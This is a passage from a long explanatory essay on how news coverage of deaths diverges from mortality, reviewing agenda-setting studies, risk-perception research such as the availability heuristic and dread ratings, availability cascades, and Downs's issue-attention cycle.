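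The effect is also tiny compared with the gap in coverage. Per death, homicide got roughly 450 times as much attention from the *New York Times* as heart disease. If each extra negative word raises clicks by 2.3%, compounded, a headline would need about 270 of them to multiply its clicks by 450. But editors could amplify a small reader preference by dropping whatever does slightly worse, month after month, so the trials don't rule out that readers strongly influence coverage.

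Whether editors let audience figures guide their coverage depends a good deal on the newsroom. *Data-Driven Editorial?* compares Gawker Media and the *New York Times*, which both bought the same audience-tracking software. The figures were highly visible and influential at Gawker, while editors at the *Times* often used them to back up decisions they had already made. Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, studied 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 outlets popular in the United States. Topics that drew more likes, comments and shares later got more coverage, but outlets varied widely. A handful of right-wing outlets responded most, and they responded to partisan politics more than to entertainment. Bruns (2026), in *Introducing the Bartik Instrument to Assess the Relationship between Audience Engagement*, summarises newer work from a conference, which found that audiences and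 newsrooms influence each other.

Readers' interests probably matter, since crime was a staple of local news long before anyone could count clicks. Even when people choose what to look up, only a small minority search for information about heart disease, according to the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019). But the news prompts many searches, so they are imperfect evidence of what people would want without it.

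### How much of the gap is defensible?

Ritchie, Acisu and Mathieu, like most people, don't think coverage should match mortality exactly. They say a newspaper about heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business. A better reason is that news exists to report change and help people prevent harm, and a count of deaths doesn't measure either. Zaller's burglar alarm standard rests on a similar idea.

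Suppose that a homicide takes four times as many years of life as a death from heart disease, that homicides are four times as preventable, and that half the homicide articles are false hits. These numbers are invented, and the second is probably too generous, since much heart disease is preventable. Together they would shrink the gap by a factor of 32, from about 450 to 14. So the reply could explain much of the gap, but homicide would still get about 14 times the coverage it warrants relative to heart disease.

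Terrorism is harder to judge because the death toll in a quiet year understates the danger. Spreading the nearly 3,000 deaths of 11 September 2001 over the 22 years of Isch's study would raise the yearly toll from 16 to about 150, and the ratio would fall below 3,000. If nine in ten of the articles were about foreign conflicts, excluding them would bring the ratio below 300. Someone who thinks a far deadlier attack is likely could justify more coverage, but would have to estimate its probability.

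Sorting deaths by what caused the disease or injury also tests the claim about prevention directly. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* did this for causes such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms. Tobacco was responsible for nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but had the fewest media mentions of any cause, about 169,000 a year. Motor vehicles caused less than 1% of deaths and had about 982,000 mentions. Poor diet had the most mentions, but the rank correlation between deaths and coverage across all the causes was practically zero (−0.02). If editors were choosing stories for their power to prevent deaths, tobacco should have had much more coverage.

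The articles' content is another problem for the prevention argument. Isch's study labelled the remedies in 1,540 articles, about 100 for each risk. Articles on terrorism and homicide often discussed laws and policing, while those on chronic illness concentrated on what individuals could do, such as exercising or losing weight, rather than on what governments could do.

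## How coverage changes what the public calls important

American newspapers publish far more about homicide than about heart disease, which matters mainly if coverage affects readers' priorities. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Researchers have been testing this claim for more than fifty years. It is hard to test because a war or a recession changes both the news and people's priorities, so the two would often match even if nobody read a newspaper.

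### A near-perfect match in Chapel Hill

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first well-known test during the 1968 presidential campaign (Weiss, 2009, *Agenda-Setting Theory*). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should do something about. The question began "What are you most concerned about these days?", but voters had to come up with the problems themselves, so it measured salience, meaning which problems came to mind. McCombs and Shaw then measured how much space and time nine news outlets gave each issue. The ranking of issues by voters matched the ranking by coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.9.

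The match between press and voters is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison covered only five broad issues. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's two ranks. If voters reverse two neighbouring issues and otherwise agree with the press, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Reversing a second, separate pair of neighbours lowers it to 0.8. Five of the 120 possible orders of five issues give at least 0.9, so two unrelated rankings would match this well about 4% of the time.

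The study has bigger problems than chance, though. The correlation compares only the order of the issues, so it could be perfect even if the press gave its top issue 30% of the coverage and 80% of voters named it. McCombs and Shaw also questioned the voters only once, so they couldn't see anyone's priorities change. And with the country at war in Vietnam and riots in its cities, voters and editors could have arrived at similar lists independently.

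### Why the correlations are so high

McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 later studies, most of which found correlations of 0.5 or more between news coverage and what the public calls important. *A Meta-Analysis of News Media's Public Agenda-Setting Effects* (Luo, Burley and colleagues, 2019) combined 67 studies published between 1972 and 2015 and found an average correlation of about 0.49, though results varied a great deal between studies. McCombs's examples include correlations of 0.39 in a Japanese mayoral election and 0.90 for the main newspaper in Pamplona, Spain. In Buenos Aires, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.80 in about a month as an election approached.

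An average of 0.49 is unusually high for communication research. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized* reports an average effect of 0.21 across 149 meta-analyses. But many agenda-setting studies average people's answers before comparing them with the news, which can make a weak influence look strong.

If each voter's priorities correlate with the media agenda at only r = 0.2, and voters depart from it in unrelated ways, averaging many voters cancels out most of the departures. The correlation for a group of n voters is then r/√(r² + (1 − r²)/n). For 100 voters this is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.0096), or about 0.90. A hundred voters whose individual priorities only loosely match the media agenda could therefore, in principle, produce the Chapel Hill result. Real neighbours share experiences, so their departures wouldn't cancel out as fully.

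A correlation of 0.2 between the media agenda and one person's agenda is realistic. *Who Is Affecting Who* compared the media agenda with the posts of 72,344 Twitter users and found an average correlation of 0.20. The correlation was significantly positive for 30% of users and significantly negative for 18%. If the agendas were unrelated, those two shares should be about equal, so the agendas are connected, but loosely.

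The average correlation is also less informative because results vary between studies. *Unresolved heterogeneity in meta-analysis* argues that communication researchers concentrate on average effects and rarely find out why studies disagree. Combining hundreds of correlations can't establish whether press coverage or the public's priorities changed first.

### Comparing both with real conditions

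*The Issues of the Sixties* (Funkhouser, 1973) compared news coverage during the 1960s with public opinion and with the realities behind the issues. News magazine coverage correlated strongly (0.78) with answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question, but coverage did not match actual conditions well. Stories about Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots peaked before the events did. Funkhouser's companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), concluded that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve attention when they got it.

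This is better evidence than the Chapel Hill study. If people were responding only to conditions, their answers should have followed conditions more closely than they followed magazine coverage. But the right measure of conditions is hard to choose. The number of troops in Vietnam, for example, is a poor measure of how much was at stake when the first were sent, and heavy coverage early in a war may be a useful warning.

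*Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) reviews a later study that compared which issues were prominent together in American news and in Gallup answers from 2007 to 2011. The annual correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.87. To test which came first, the researchers also compared earlier coverage with later answers, and earlier answers with later coverage. Six of the nine tests suggested that the media led, two that the public led, and one that each influenced the other. This is weak evidence that the media led, because even if we leave out the mutual result, a fair coin would come up heads at least six times in eight about 14% of the time. The review also points out that events could have driven both coverage and answers.

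### Editing the evening news

An experiment can change news coverage while holding events constant. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut $20 each to take part. Participants answered a questionnaire on the first day and again on the sixth. On each of the four days in between, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had edited it to emphasise one problem by removing some stories and inserting others, all from real broadcasts.

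Four questions measured how important participants thought each problem was, giving a score between 4 and 20. The last column below shows how much more that score rose among people who saw the extra stories than among people who did not, adjusted for their starting scores.

| Problem emphasised | Extra coverage over the week | Change in rank | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (1980) | 18 minutes | 6th to 2nd | 1.7 points |
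| Defence (1981) | 17 minutes | 6th to 4th | 1.1 points |
| Pollution (1981) | 15 minutes | 5th to 2nd | 2.0 points |
| Inflation (1981) | 21 minutes | no clear effect | 0.2 points |

Less than twenty minutes of television had a measurable effect, but the ranks make it look larger than it was. In 1980 defence rose four places by gaining 1.7 points out of a possible 16, presumably because several problems had similar scores.

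The experiments were also small, with 28 and 44 participants. Iyengar and colleagues randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, so there were even fewer independent units. They asked the final questions 24 hours after the last broadcast and could not say how much longer the effect lasted.

Viewers who remembered more of the stories were no more likely to raise their rating of the problem's importance. Those who thought of objections to the stories raised it less (a correlation of −0.40), and viewers who knew more about politics objected more, so the least informed viewers were the easiest to influence.

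McCombs describes a seemingly opposite pattern. In survey research, people's priorities matched television's agenda most closely among those who found politics relevant and felt unsure about it (0.55), and hardly at all among those with little interest (0.05). The findings probably differ because uninterested people are easy to influence but seldom watch the news, while everyone in the New Haven study watched it.

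The stories also affected how people judged the president, an effect known as priming. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated with their overall ratings of him at 0.88 if they had seen the extra defence stories, and at 0.53 if they hadn't.

### Randomising real news

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, ran an experiment with real news outlets instead of in a laboratory. They spent nearly five years recruiting 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, a group of two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and flipped a coin to decide which week the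 articles would run. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

On average, about three extra articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts in the policy area over the following six days, or roughly 4,500 per article. Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had nearly disappeared by the sixth. Over the week, posts were 10.4% above their normal volume. The paper's headline figure of 62.7% is higher because it compares the week's extra posts with a single day's normal volume.

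The true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. To save money, King and colleagues added trials only until the result was statistically significant. They explain that a rough confidence interval would therefore run from about zero to twice the estimate, though values near the estimate are more likely. They also chose quiet weeks, and a larger outlet might have more influence. When the *New York Times* reported that fracking could affect drinking water, and little else was happening in that area, posts about water rose by more than 300% for a day. But they picked this single story afterwards, and it was not a randomised trial.

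The number of different people posting on the first day also rose, by 23.9%, so the increase did not come only from the same enthusiasts posting more. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. But the researchers measured what people talked about, not what they considered most important. Zhang (2021) treats survey answers and social media posts as two versions of the public agenda, and they can easily differ. For example, someone who posts about water might still tell Gallup that inflation is the most important problem.

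Together, the two experiments leave little doubt that coverage can direct attention. They don't show how much of the national ranking of problems comes from the news, because nobody has randomised months of national coverage and then asked people what they think the country's most important problem is.

### What people notice without the news

Even without the news, people can see that eggs cost more than last month, and they hear about layoffs from friends and burglaries from neighbours. Wlezien explained most of the variation in economic answers to Gallup's question without counting news stories. People must have learned some of that economic information from the news, but the result leaves limited room for coverage to change economic answers independently of the economy.

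*Television News, Real-World Cues, and Changes in the Public Agenda* (Behr and Iyengar, 1985) analyzed news coverage and real-world conditions together for energy, inflation and unemployment. It found that conditions such as rising prices affected public priorities independently of coverage, so a study that leaves them out will overstate the effect of news. Television coverage also affected priorities on some issues. *Does Newspaper Coverage Mediate the Economic Vote?* (Peress, 2017) made a similar comparison for elections, using more than two million articles from 16 democracies, and found that voters respond directly to unemployment.

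The influence may even run from the public to the news. Audiences show news organisations what they want through ratings and purchases, as Weiss notes, and journalists live in the same economy as everyone else. *Does newspaper coverage influence or reflect public perceptions of the economy?* (Hopkins, Kim and Kim, 2017) found that changes in newspaper coverage did not systematically come before changes in what people thought of the economy. If people become gloomy first and newspapers follow, the correlation between coverage and opinion can be mistaken for agenda-setting.

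An earlier analysis on Good Authority ran such a test on about 150,000 economic stories from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. It counted how often nine word stems, such as "inflat" and "unemploy", appeared each month and compared the totals with a long-running consumer survey. The measure is crude because a story about falling unemployment contains the same stem as one about rising unemployment. Errors of this kind make any influence of the press harder to detect. *It's (Change in) the (Future) Economy, Stupid*, which used 30,000 stories over 30 years, found that coverage and public opinion influenced each other.

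These economic studies are strong evidence that the public doesn't simply take its views from the press. But most of them measure whether people think the economy is doing well or badly, not whether they name it as the country's most important problem. Two people can agree that prices are rising quickly but disagree about whether inflation or crime matters more. Coverage could influence that judgment without changing how well anyone thinks the economy is doing.

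Media coverage doesn't always change what the public calls important. McCombs gives the example of Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which got enormous coverage for months. Most Americans still refused to treat it as relevant to how well Clinton was governing.

### Problems nobody has experienced

Agenda-setting is hardest for prices and jobs because people have so much other information about them. Zucker (1978) proposed that the news matters more for "unobtrusive" issues, which few people experience directly, and later researchers have largely accepted this. Zamith, in *Agenda Setting Theory*, gives international affairs as an example of an unobtrusive issue.

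Exaggerated coverage distorts people's judgment of a problem more when they have less personal experience of it. Suppose people judge how serious a problem is by averaging all the signals they get, with a news story counting as much as a personal experience. Someone who notices prices on 100 shopping trips and reads 25 stories about inflation gets 20% of their signals from the news. If the stories exaggerate inflation by half, their estimate will be 10% too high. If they read 25 equally exaggerated stories about a distant famine, which they have no experience of, their estimate will be 50% too high. If there are no stories, they won't think of the famine at all.

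The New Haven results fit this pattern. Participants' ratings of the importance of defence and pollution rose, but their ratings of inflation, which they all experienced when shopping, did not. Most of the defence stories covered conditions few viewers could see for themselves, such as falling weapons production and the National Guard's dilapidated equipment. Iyengar and colleagues instead argued that the inflation rating could hardly rise because it was already 18.5 out of 20. Both explanations are plausible, and three problems are too few to choose between them.

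Coverage probably has the most influence where people are least able to check it against their own experience. Readers can compare stories about inflation with their grocery bills, but hardly anyone has firsthand experience of terrorism, which newspapers cover heavily. However, a problem people have not experienced may also seem irrelevant to them, and people tend not to read about subjects they find irrelevant. Coverage of such a problem could therefore have a large effect on each person who reads it, but few people would read it.

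Agenda-setting also depends on people trusting the source. A study of 16 countries, described in the University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018), linked the strength of this effect to economic development, media freedom, and people's age, education and politics. Zamith notes that the effect is weaker where governments tightly control the media, because people trust the news less and look for information elsewhere.

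### When everyone sees different news

McCombs and Shaw could describe the news in Chapel Hill by looking at nine outlets. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) describes agenda-setting on today's platforms as decentralised, continuous and personalised, with feeds and notifications selecting much of what people see. If everyone sees a different mix of stories, there may no longer be one media agenda for the public to adopt.

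Outlets with different politics often cover the same problems. Vargo and Guo (2017) found in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting* that American online news sources had very similar agendas in 2015, but that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* no longer led and were more likely to follow partisan websites. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* cites a study in which the issue networks of pro-government and opposition media had a correlation of 0.96. It also reports that the priorities of Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's supporters matched those of several kinds of media, including outlets that favoured the other party.

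People can therefore call the same problems important while disagreeing about almost everything to do with them. The same review discusses Hsiao and Hindman's 2026 comparison of right-wing YouTube news with its viewer comments as an example of how an audience can take up an issue but judge it differently. This kind of fragmentation affects opinions more than attention.

Traditional news also seems to have kept some of its influence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) summarises research in Sweden by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that people came to see issues as more important over time if traditional outlets covered them heavily. They found no such effect for issues with little coverage.

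The clearer change is in who can start the process. *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026) points out that politicians, parties and ordinary citizens can now raise an issue on social media, and traditional outlets may then pick it up. Those outlets also face pressure to attract engagement. A newspaper story that seems to set the public agenda may repeat what part of the public was already discussing, so reverse causation is even harder to rule out than it was for economic news.

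None of this newer work randomised coverage, as King and colleagues did, so it can't measure how much influence the news has lost. The gap between Chapel Hill's correlation of 0.9 and the 0.20 for individual Twitter users could come from averaging alone. If 100 people each have a correlation of 0.2 with the news, their average can have a correlation of 0.9, so the voters of 1968 may have followed the news no more closely than Twitter users did.

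## How people judge which dangers deserve worry

Hardly anyone who has seen forty stories about murder and one about diabetes looks up the death rates before deciding how much to worry about each. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make these judgments without such data, but one of their most quoted findings is less well established than its fame suggests.

### Judging by what comes to mind

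In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. Someone might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. This often works because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

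Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. But 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters, presumably because words that begin with letters like K are much easier to think of.

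The five letters were not a fair sample, though. By the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and they picked five of those. Someone who answered "first" for every consonant would be right more often than not. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a broader set of letters in 1998, people's answers did not fit the availability explanation.

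### Forty-one ways to die

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested the idea on causes of death. They told 40 students that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few wild guesses. The last column shows each average divided by the estimate that the overall trend in the students' answers predicts for a cause with that many actual deaths.

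| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

The students' answers spanned far too narrow a range. They generally guessed too high for causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and too low for the rest. They put homicide, which often appears in lists of overestimated dangers, at less than half its true number. That guess was high only relative to their guesses for other causes of similar size, for which the trend implied an estimate of about 4,000 deaths.

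The estimates also depended on the figure the students started from. A second group, who learned that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes.

Mistakes about which cause kills more people are harder to explain away. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but in a separate test only 20% of students knew that strokes killed more. Members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers chose as some of the best-informed people in town, did little better, at 23%.

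Telling people how publicity and vivid memories mislead them didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new participants 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. On average, 53.8% of those who also read an explanation of these biases improved on the earlier answers, compared with 52.4% of those who didn't.

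News coverage was an obvious possible cause. Over the 184 days the researchers checked, the local newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed up in 1979 by examining two newspapers on opposite coasts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease.

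People's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the two newspapers reported. With the true death rates held constant, the correlation was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other, so the match did not arise just because newspapers and people both followed the true rates. But Slovic and colleagues warned that people's opinions could be influencing the news instead.

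### Biased news, less biased readers

Psychologists cited these results for decades as evidence that distorted news distorts people's judgement. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) looked for replications and found two, from Germany and Switzerland, that measured both media coverage and people's estimates. Pachur compared each cause's rank by actual deaths with its rank by media coverage and by people's estimates.

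In all three countries, the media overrepresented dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and floods, and underrepresented quiet ones, such as diabetes. People made the same mistake only in the original American data. Together, the three datasets favoured the hypothesis of no such bias in people's judgements by about seven to one. Adding eight datasets without media measures cut this to about 2.5 to one, which is inconclusive, and one version of the analysis found a small bias. The results are therefore better evidence against a large bias than against any bias at all.

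People's estimates did track how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their own friends, relatives and acquaintances. This is still judgement by recall, but from a better sample. At the death rates of the 1970s, someone with 300 acquaintances would lose about one a year to heart disease and one every 36 years to homicide, so recall would rank the two causes correctly. A death from botulism would occur among those acquaintances only once in more than 300,000 years. Nobody knows a victim of a disaster that has never happened, so people have to judge rare dangers by something else.

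Pachur measured people's estimates of frequency, not how much they worry, and notes that the findings don't rule out that the news influences the public agenda. A person can know that diabetes kills more people than murder and still name crime as the country's most important problem.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

What people fear depends on much more than how many deaths they expect. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews research in which students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Yet they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than any of the other 29. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and put motor vehicles first.

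To find out what else mattered, researchers asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the harm is delayed. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could use a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce them to two dimensions. A hazard scores high on *dread* if it seems uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly, unfairly distributed and able to kill many people at once. It scores high on *unfamiliarity*, which Slovic calls "unknown risk", if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity predicted these views less well.

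Nuclear power scores near the top for both dread and unfamiliarity. Driving is familiar and scores roughly in the middle for dread, since drivers feel in control and most crashes kill only a few people. The hazards Slovic studied were mostly technologies and activities, and did not include pandemics. By the same definitions, a new pandemic would score high on dread. It would also score high on unfamiliarity at first, but that score would fall as people learned about the disease and lived with it. Seasonal flu would score much lower on both.

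These results, like those of the Chapel Hill study, are based on averages over many people, so they show more about how hazards differ than about how one person's fears arise.

A name alone can also change people's reactions. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only figures for its risks, without knowing which technology they described.

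### When the numbers hardly register

People's reactions often respond weakly to how many people a danger would hurt and to how probable it is.

In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. One explanation for this insensitivity to scale is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and choose an amount based on how it makes them feel.

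This result is extreme. The survey described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so all three numbers may have seemed small. The economist Richard Carson responded in 1997 with a list of more than thirty surveys in which people did offer more money to protect more. But their offers usually grew much more slowly than the benefit, so the evidence better supports the conclusion that people respond too little to scale than that they ignore it.

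Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested the effect of probability in 2001. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid either a possible $20 loss or a possible painful but harmless electric shock, and got these median answers:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The students would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain loss of money as an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a nearly certain shock as an unlikely one. Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that strong feelings make people overlook probability, which is the usual explanation of probability neglect. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov questioned this in 2010, after finding that people were similarly insensitive to probability with ordinary objects that nobody feels strongly about. It is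 easy to calculate 1% of $20, but there is no obvious way to calculate 1% of a shock or a coffee mug. People may therefore neglect probability as much because the calculation is awkward as because they are afraid.

People can also treat a small probability as if it were zero. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) discusses experiments in which people tended to prefer insuring against likely small losses to insuring against unlikely large ones. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. Flood-plain residents seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen.

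Dangers that nobody mentions are especially easy to overlook. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. One group saw the full diagram and assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another saw it without the starter, ignition and mischief branches. Its figure for "other" should have risen to 46.8% but only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

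### How one person's worry becomes everyone's

People also learn what to worry about from each other. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a self-reinforcing version of this, which they call an availability cascade. When someone voices a fear, the danger comes to mind more easily for others and so seems more believable. Some of them repeat the fear, which makes the danger more believable still.

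People judge dangers partly by what others believe, which can mislead a crowd even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose residents decide one after another whether a factory is dangerous, when it is in fact safe. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three and can hear what earlier residents concluded. There is a 1-in-9 chance that the first two both have wrong clues and say the factory is dangerous. Even if the third resident has a correct clue, the first two conclusions outweigh it, so it is sensible to conclude that the factory is dangerous. Everyone after that is in the same position, so two wrong clues can lead a thousand residents to agree.

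People also go along with popular fears to protect their reputations. Doubters may seem callous or in the pay of industry, so they keep quiet, and others take their silence for agreement. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this can deliberately start a cascade of fear by publicising a vivid case.

The debate about recombinant DNA in the 1970s followed much of this pattern. The scientists themselves were the first to raise the possibility that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm, and they won praise for being responsible. Then, according to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists who had urged caution came to be seen as villains.

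In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic effects. In their account, scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on information about an event or from a report, and each selects some details, plays them up or down and adds an interpretation. People then act on what they have heard, for example by protesting, avoiding a product or selling their homes. Those actions have their own costs, which can spread to other companies and industries and make further news.

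Slovic uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to show how far the effects can spread. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it contributed to stricter regulation of the whole nuclear industry and more opposition to reactors. The same process can make a danger seem smaller if each person who passes on the news finds it too dull or familiar to emphasize.

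The idea that society amplifies or weakens risks explains public reactions better than it predicts them. Almost any reaction fits, because a strong one counts as amplification and a weak one as weakening. Calling a reaction "amplified" also assumes that the experts' estimate of the risk was right. A cascade of public concern can be useful when the danger is real, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns to start them sometimes benefit society. They want safeguards against the harmful ones, including more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands and a scientific database on risks that anyone can easily use.

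### Are people wrong to fear some deaths more?

Many of these findings look like mistakes only if every death counts the same. People who rate nuclear power as riskier than driving may know that it kills fewer people, as the students and League members knew. They may object more to a danger that someone else imposes on them, or that harms people who get none of the benefits. Most legal systems also distinguish between deaths, treating a murder as worse than a fatal fall.

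Dread can also be a rough guide to expected harm, because people who ask whether a technology *could* kill thousands at once are considering disasters that last year's death count leaves out. A disaster that kills 10,000 people in one town may do more damage than 10,000 scattered deaths, because the town loses its doctors, employers and families at once.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) take the defence further in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, who favours expert cost-benefit analysis. They argue that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people should live, which experts have no special authority to settle. They concede that leaving these decisions to experts might spare the law a divisive fight over whose values to endorse, but they would rather find democratic procedures that are rational and respect different cultures.

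People may care more about accidents than strokes, but that doesn't excuse the factual error of believing that accidents kill more people. Values also don't explain why people would treat 200,000 birds as worth barely more than 2,000. Someone who especially dreads a kind of death should be more troubled when it threatens a hundred times as many victims.

The defence also weakens when people fear one danger and overlook the danger of avoiding it. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, points out that every precaution creates risks of its own, and that which risks people notice often depends on how easily they come to mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans had good reason to hate terrorism, but the many who drove instead of flying chose the more dangerous way to travel. Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year because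 of the switch.

Anyone who defends a gap in attention on these grounds should say how much worse the dreaded death is. Even after generous allowances for years of life lost, preventability and false hits, homicide got about 14 times the coverage it warranted relative to heart disease. Justifying this remaining gap by dread or unfairness means believing that a year of life lost to homicide is about 14 times as bad as one lost to heart disease. Some people may believe that, but they should then give similar weight to other deaths that people inflict on strangers, including those from air pollution.

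## How attention to a problem rises, competes and fades

A yearly attention ratio doesn't show how unevenly attention is spread over time. A problem can go unnoticed for decades, fill the news for a month and then drop out of it, even though the problem itself has hardly changed. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in a 1972 essay on environmental policy, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length.

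### Downs's five stages

Downs's cycle begins with a harm that worries some experts but that the public hardly notices. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public does notice. In the second stage, a dramatic event makes people alarmed about the problem and confident that the government can soon fix it. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the harm, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. In the fourth, they become discouraged, threatened or bored, and turn to a newer problem. The fifth is a long period of low attention, with occasional revivals of interest. The agencies and programmes created during the burst of attention usually outlast it, and the problem gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it.

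Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They mostly hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population. The arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problems are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. By these criteria, inflation should not follow the cycle, since nearly everyone pays higher prices. Gallup's results for 2026 fit this. The share of Americans naming an economic problem stayed between 25% and 38% from January to September, while the share naming immigration rose from 10% to 20% in February and fell to 8% by May.

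FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* (2026) links the jump in the share of people naming immigration to immigration agents' killing of two US citizens in January. But 19% had already named immigration in December, so January's 10% may have been unusually low.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in what the US government did. They collected 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak, and the peaks came at different times. Defence had 61% of its changes in the 1940s, and environmental policy had 67% of its changes in the 1970s. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards, as Downs's last stage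 implies.

The peaks alone are weak evidence, because any series split into five decades has a highest decade. If the changes were spread evenly, each decade would have 20% of them. Natural resources peaked at only 29%, after an earlier high of 26% in the 1930s. Defence had a real peak, but a world war caused it. A rise and fall in attention supports Downs only if the problem has not risen and fallen in the same way. Funkhouser's finding that news coverage of Vietnam and urban riots peaked before the events did is better evidence of that difference.

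### Arenas with limited room

Downs followed one problem at a time, but the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that a problem's fate depends on which others it competes with. Problems compete in "public arenas", such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, charitable foundations and television dramas. Each arena has a carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many columns, a committee so many days for hearings and a foundation so much money. People also have only so much compassion to spare beyond their own troubles. On this view, the number of recognised problems depends more on how much room these arenas have than on how many harms exist in the world.

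Hilgartner and Bosk thought the arenas favour drama and novelty, and that the people working in them watch each other. A problem that succeeds in one arena therefore has a better chance in the next, and a few problems can dominate several at once. *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022) describes much the same pattern on the internet, where attention is limited and very unevenly spread, and whatever is already popular tends to become more popular.

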